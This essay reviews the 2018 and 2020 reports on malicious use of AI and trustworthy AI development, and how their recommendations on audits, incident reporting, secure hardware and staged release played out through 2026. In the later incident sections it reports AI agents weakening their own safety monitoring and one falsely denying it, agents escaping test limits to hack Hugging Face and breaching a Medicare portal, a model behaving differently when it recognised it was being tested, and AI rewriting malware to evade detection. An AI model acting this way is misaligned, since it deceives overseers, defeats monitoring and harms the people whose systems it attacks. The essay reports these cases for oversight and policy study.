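Auditors and accident investigators need records of how people designed, trained and used an AI system. Aircraft carry flight recorders, but AI systems had no standard equivalent. The report recommended that standards bodies work with industry and academia on requirements for these records, called audit trails, in safety-critical uses. It also recommended making the standards free, since many technical standards cost money to read.

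A log may show what a system did without showing why. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its results, and the report recommended that developers and funders support work that would help auditors assess risk. A good explanation has to be both understandable and faithful to what the model does. The report raised concerns about explanations that are clear but false, because they would give people unjustified trust.

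The remaining software recommendation was about privacy. Training data often contains sensitive information. Methods for protecting it existed, but most developers lacked the skill to use them and had no common standards for comparing them. Brundage and colleagues asked developers to build, share and use tools that would solve both problems. They discussed three main techniques. Federated learning trains a model across many phones or organisations without collecting their raw data in one place. Encrypted computation lets a model work on data that its operator cannot read. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution.

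*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* explains the use of noise with a survey in which people flip coins. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Anyone who flips heads answers truthfully. Anyone who flips tails flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. About 250 people will say yes because of the second flip. If 350 people say yes in total, about 100 of the roughly 500 truthful answers were yes, so the researchers can estimate that 20% of people have cheated. But nobody can tell whether a particular person said yes truthfully or because of the second flip.

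### Hardware

A secure enclave is an isolated environment within a computer that protects a program and its data even if an attacker gets into the rest of the machine. iPhones use one to store the data for face recognition. In AI, enclaves could support a developer's claim that nobody can steal its model or read its users' data. However, researchers have sometimes broken into enclaves.

Brundage and colleagues cited a test of how this protection affects training speed and accuracy. With an enclave, an image-recognition model took 12.9 minutes for each pass through its training data, about 5% longer than the 12.3 minutes it took without one. Its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%, which means it made about a fifth more mistakes. The test used an ordinary processor, but developers were increasingly training large models on specialised chips that had no enclaves. The report therefore asked industry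 and academia to develop security features for those chips, or at least agree on good practice for using secure hardware.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also recommended that at least one AI laboratory measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail. Developers often published such figures but had no standard way to calculate them. For example, a simple count of operations gives equal weight to low-precision and high-precision calculations, even though high-precision ones require more hardware resources.

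Better figures would help an auditor look for work that a developer had not reported. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 chips and the audit covers 90 days, so the chips could have done 900,000 chip-days of work. The company reports using 300,000 for the project, and its logs account for another 100,000. The remaining 500,000 chip-days need an explanation.

This gap would not prove that the company had hidden a project, because chips also sit idle or break down. If records showed that the chips were in use 60% of the time, the company would have used 540,000 chip-days, and only 140,000 would remain unexplained. The calculation would also miss any chips the company had rented elsewhere without telling the auditor.

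The last recommendation was public money for academics' computing power, which Clark was already lobbying for. Academics have less financial interest in the results than companies do. With more computing power, they could run their own copies of a model and test it more thoroughly than a company's website allows. They could also build open-source alternatives. Companies already donated some computing time, but the authors considered this unreliable because it depended on the companies' fortunes.

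### Reception and criticism

The institutions behind the report promoted it in different ways. *Towards trustworthy AI*, an announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, called the mechanisms "voluntary". In it, Haydn Belfield, a lead author, spoke of a "crisis of trust" but said almost all developers wanted to behave well and had not known what to do. The Partnership on AI's *PAI researchers co-author multistakeholder report on verifying claims for AI development* put more emphasis on outsiders, who could use the mechanisms to decide what to demand of developers.

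Press coverage was calmer than in 2018. VentureBeat and Global Government Forum (*AI experts call for bias bounties to boost ethics scrutiny*) both put the bounties in their headlines and mentioned the regulatory market. Skynet Today's newsletter, *Last Week in AI News #61*, opened with a short, neutral summary.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) adopts the report's account of third-party auditing and repeats its call for a task force, in places almost word for word. One of its arguments for audits is that academics will play a smaller role in scrutinising industry's largest models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) also cites the report.

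A voluntary toolbox could do a lot of good if Belfield was right that developers mainly lacked methods, but much less if they lacked a reason to use them. Brundage and colleagues did not ask a legislature to make anything compulsory in their ten recommendations, but they wrote in their conclusion that regulation would be necessary to ensure that developers provide evidence for important claims.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gave several reasons why verification would not be enough. A developer can more easily show that a system scored well on one safety test than show that it is safe, which is what people want to know. Customers may not ask for evidence, because convenience and brand loyalty also influence them. And when someone proves a claim false, the people harmed by the system may lack the power to make the company change the system.

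In December 2021, twelve of the 59 authors, not including Clark, took a somewhat firmer line in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, published in the journal Science (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). They kept the seven institutional and software mechanisms and left out the hardware ones. They wrote that audits can build trust only if failing one has meaningful consequences, and that incident sharing "could become a requirement". They noted that the European Union's proposed AI law included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors.

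Researchers have since criticised AI audits in general, and much of their criticism applies to the 2020 proposals. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. Every system they surveyed gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information, but outsiders examining AI usually had no such access. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold developers to account, and that much depended on who chose and paid the auditor and whether the results became public. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* raises most of these questions but leaves them to the task force it proposes.

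Voluntary evidence also works better if honest developers benefit from providing it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market still cannot distinguish responsible AI from AI that only appears responsible, so it does not reward the responsible kind.

Industry's role is another weakness. Manheim, Martin and colleagues argued in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility, and that internal audits easily become "safety-washing". Sixteen of the 2020 report's 59 authors listed OpenAI, Google or Intel as an affiliation. The report also names Adelard, a company where one co-author worked, as an example of a private body that could oversee developers. These connections don't invalidate the proposals, several of which would expose AI companies to more scrutiny, but they are a good reason not to let the same companies design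 the audits.

The ten recommendations give little role to the people AI systems affect, even though the report expresses regret that several such groups were absent from its workshop. Raji and colleagues gave the example of policing software. Its makers naturally attend to the police who buy it, but residents of the areas they patrol may want something quite different. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for audits by researchers and civil society groups, partly because they are more alert to affected communities and can expose "audit washing". A bias bounty would let a resident report a problem with the policing software, but the developer would still decide whether it counted.

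## What became of the forecasts and recommendations

When the 2018 report came out, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they expected such attacks soon. They considered only technology that seemed plausible within five years, so February 2023 is a fair date to judge their forecasts. By then criminals and propagandists had tried several of the digital and political attacks in the report, mostly on a small scale, but the stronger evidence for the forecasts is more recent.

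### By February 2023

In an early case in 2019, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to criminals because he thought he was talking to his boss at the German parent company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The company's insurer believed that software had imitated the boss's voice. That December, Facebook removed a network of hundreds of accounts, some with computer-generated faces as profile pictures.

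In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and Zelensky dismissed it the same day. The 2018 report had predicted that AI would let more people carry out attacks. A first sign of this came in January 2023, when the security company Check Point reported in *OPWNAI* that people on criminal forums were sharing malicious programs they had written with ChatGPT, and that some of them seemed unable to program.

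The forecast that attacks would come soon was therefore right. But none of these cases involved mass spear phishing, and the forged video was much less realistic than the "highly realistic" ones described in the report.

### Attacks since 2023

Much of the later evidence comes from AI companies that monitor their own products for abuse. OpenAI began reporting misuse publicly in early 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to KERO's *Evolution, not revolution*. Most of them used ChatGPT to improve tactics they already had. For example, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) described Russian-language groups that tried to refine programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, again found that attackers combined AI with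 ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used several companies' models in one operation.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stood out for how well they could organise AI systems to do the work, rather than for their technical skill.

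The closest match to the 2018 forecasts is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. AI registered web addresses for the group's phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote and retested it until nothing detected it. Brundage and colleagues had described almost the same loop, in which an attacker submits many variants of a program to a public scanning service and AI learns which ones escape detection.

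Other attackers in the same account were ordinary criminals. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. One affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let a program log in without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work, an example of the scalability that the 2018 report described.

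The 2018 report predicted that attacks would be harder to trace, stressing that a machine lets the attacker stay away from the scene. This prediction also has some support, though for a different reason. Anthropic found that individuals could now carry out sophisticated attacks, so investigators could no longer assume that a government was behind one.

These accounts are limited as evidence because the companies chose their most notable cases and can't see what people do with models running on their own computers. It is also hard to know how much an attacker would have achieved without AI.

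Counts of software flaws come from a wider range of organisations. By mid-November 2026, these organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has risen with the total, to about 1,400.

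Many of the people finding these flaws are defenders. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious ones. The 2018 report expressed hope for this, but finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

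### Propaganda, surveillance and physical attacks

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). They also ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

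The 2018 report correctly predicted that propagandists would use AI, which clearly made some of their work cheaper. But the Russian campaign also needed an office and employees, and the Iranian one needed editors willing to print its articles. The Iranian comments suggest that the hardest part is still getting people to pay attention to them, rather than writing them.

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence includes a story about a government that uses AI to find a protester. Anthropic later disrupted similar real attempts to use Claude for surveillance systems that would identify and monitor dissidents.

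The forecasts of physical attacks have the least support so far. There is little public evidence of criminals or terrorists using autonomous drone swarms, self-aiming rifles or service robots carrying bombs, or of anyone causing crashes by altering road signs to fool self-driving cars. Armed forces have gone further. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a link to their operator had been used in Libya. There are also signs of demand for such technology. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes attempts to use the model for weapons software, and a Russian espionage group stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the gap between attack and defence would grow faster in the physical world than online, but online attacks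 are much better documented so far.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

The 2018 report's recommendation to consider publishing less had its first big test in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. OpenAI released only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, and the training data and code. Clark, Brundage and Dario Amodei, who had all co-written the 2018 report, also co-wrote the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019).

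Clark became one of the main public defenders of the decision. He told MIT Technology Review that such technology could be used for disinformation within a year or two, and that OpenAI was trying to get ahead of the problem. The company released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, it studied how people might misuse the model and gave outside researchers access so they could do the same.

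Critics objected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and getting publicity for it. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. Another objection was that someone else would soon build the same thing. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, researchers from Brown University, released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000.

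OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), had Irene Solaiman, Brundage and Clark as its first three authors. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the full model's text. The company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

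That result doesn't prove that the delay prevented harm. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model could have used the smaller versions or the copy from Brown, and few people seem to have done so. In 2020 Clark gave the simpler explanation that OpenAI had worried about later models and acted on an earlier one. The delay did give researchers nine months to study the model before its full release, but it also made independent research harder.

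### Restricted access in 2026

Companies now routinely restrict access to their best models. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but it has strong safeguards against requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

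This combines two ideas from the 2018 report. Customers reach both models through a provider's servers, which is central access licensing, and only selected organisations get the more permissive version, which is selective sharing. Practice has moved the way the report suggested, though a company would also have commercial reasons to keep its models on its own servers.

There is some evidence that the restrictions help. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it disrupted up to August 2026. The only misuse it reported on them was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The 2018 report had warned of a related attack on models kept on a provider's own servers.

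Someone with a stolen access key can still use a model that is kept on a server. A ShinyHunters affiliate stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Downloadable models are a bigger problem, because their developers cannot take them back or monitor how people use them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them in December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Restricting a model can therefore give defenders about half a year's head start, which is useful if they spend it repairing software. It can't keep the capability from attackers permanently, and the 2018 report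 did not predict that it would.

### Outside audits

In 2020 Brundage and colleagues asked only for a task force to study how audits of AI developers might work. Illinois has since gone much further with a law known as SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

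The law also settles some questions that the 2020 report left open. It has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor's independence will depend heavily on the conflict-of-interest rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* names laws in California and New York as the main models for the Illinois law, but neither requires an audit.

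Brundage has tried to create the kind of auditing that the 2020 report called for. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, arguing that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) put it. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from people who work at AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions the 2020 report's proposal for third-party auditing as an early clue to his plans for the institute. Gillian Hadfield, Clark's co-author on regulatory markets, is one of AVERI's advisers.

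AVERI mostly develops methods and standards, and plans only a few pilot audits of its own. It helped found a group of AI evaluators, and Brundage considers the group's first standard an early "bronze" one. He wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would settle, for example, when auditors may see how a company trains its models. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he also argued that auditors should examine whole companies rather than single models.

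### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, has already carried out an examination of this kind at Anthropic, Clark's employer. It spent part of autumn 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company gave it internal data and documents. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from AI's help with the research.

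But readers cannot check how METR reached these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

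A British House of Commons committee asked for the full version, and Anthropic refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in its letter that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the evidence, but the company should still share it with a parliamentary committee that would treat it as confidential. He gave the company until 11 December to send a copy.

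Any such audit keeps some things secret by design, but this one was weak in that the company being audited decided what everyone else could see. The company also took part voluntarily, so it could decline next time.

METR has nevertheless been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

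Clark has a large personal stake in the results of such examinations. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) put his fortune at an estimated $23.3 billion. He has pledged to give 80% of his equity to charity, but the pledge is revocable.

### Incident reports

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended that developers share incidents voluntarily. Three American states have passed laws that require it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also requires audits, obliges developers to report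 significant safety incidents, as Morrison Foerster notes.

A legal duty to disclose incidents can reduce a developer's incentive to hide them. Suppose a developer loses 5 points of reputation by disclosing an incident. If the fine for hiding it is equivalent to 20 points and the regulator discovers one hidden incident in four, the developer also loses 5 points on average by hiding it, and so gains nothing. If the fine is smaller or discovery is less likely, the developer is again better off hiding the incident. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, so the embarrassment of being caught may matter more than the fine.

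OpenAI has also disclosed incidents under its own name. By 16 October 2026 it had described 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

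This is more openness than the 2020 report found among developers, but publication can come late. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

In July several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a letter of 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the British government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, 2026). On 22 September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published letters inviting four AI companies, including Anthropic, to give evidence. The possible questions listed in its *Meta,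 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

### The other mechanisms

Both reports recommended red teaming, which is now common among large developers. Some of them also let outsiders do it, and METR, for example, has red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their AI agents.

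Bounties have spread too, though more for safety than for bias. Twitter ran a contest in 2021 to find bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could find a single prompt that defeated its biological safeguards. Bounties can also reward criminals. One of those in Anthropic's September account claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he was also extorting.

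Secure enclaves are now available on the specialised chips that lacked them in 2020. Nvidia introduced the feature with its H100 chip in 2022. The protection is still imperfect. In 2025, academics demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server steal the keys used to prove that an enclave is genuine.

Measuring computing power now has legal consequences, because California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which are a basic form of audit trail.

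Interpretability has begun to help with risk assessment. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal signals that the model recognised it was being tested. When they suppressed those signals, the model sometimes behaved worse. Privacy protection still greatly reduces performance. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, and said its abilities were comparable to those of unprotected models from about five years earlier.

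Governments have also started to give academics the computing power that Clark lobbied for. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, came fully into service in July 2025.
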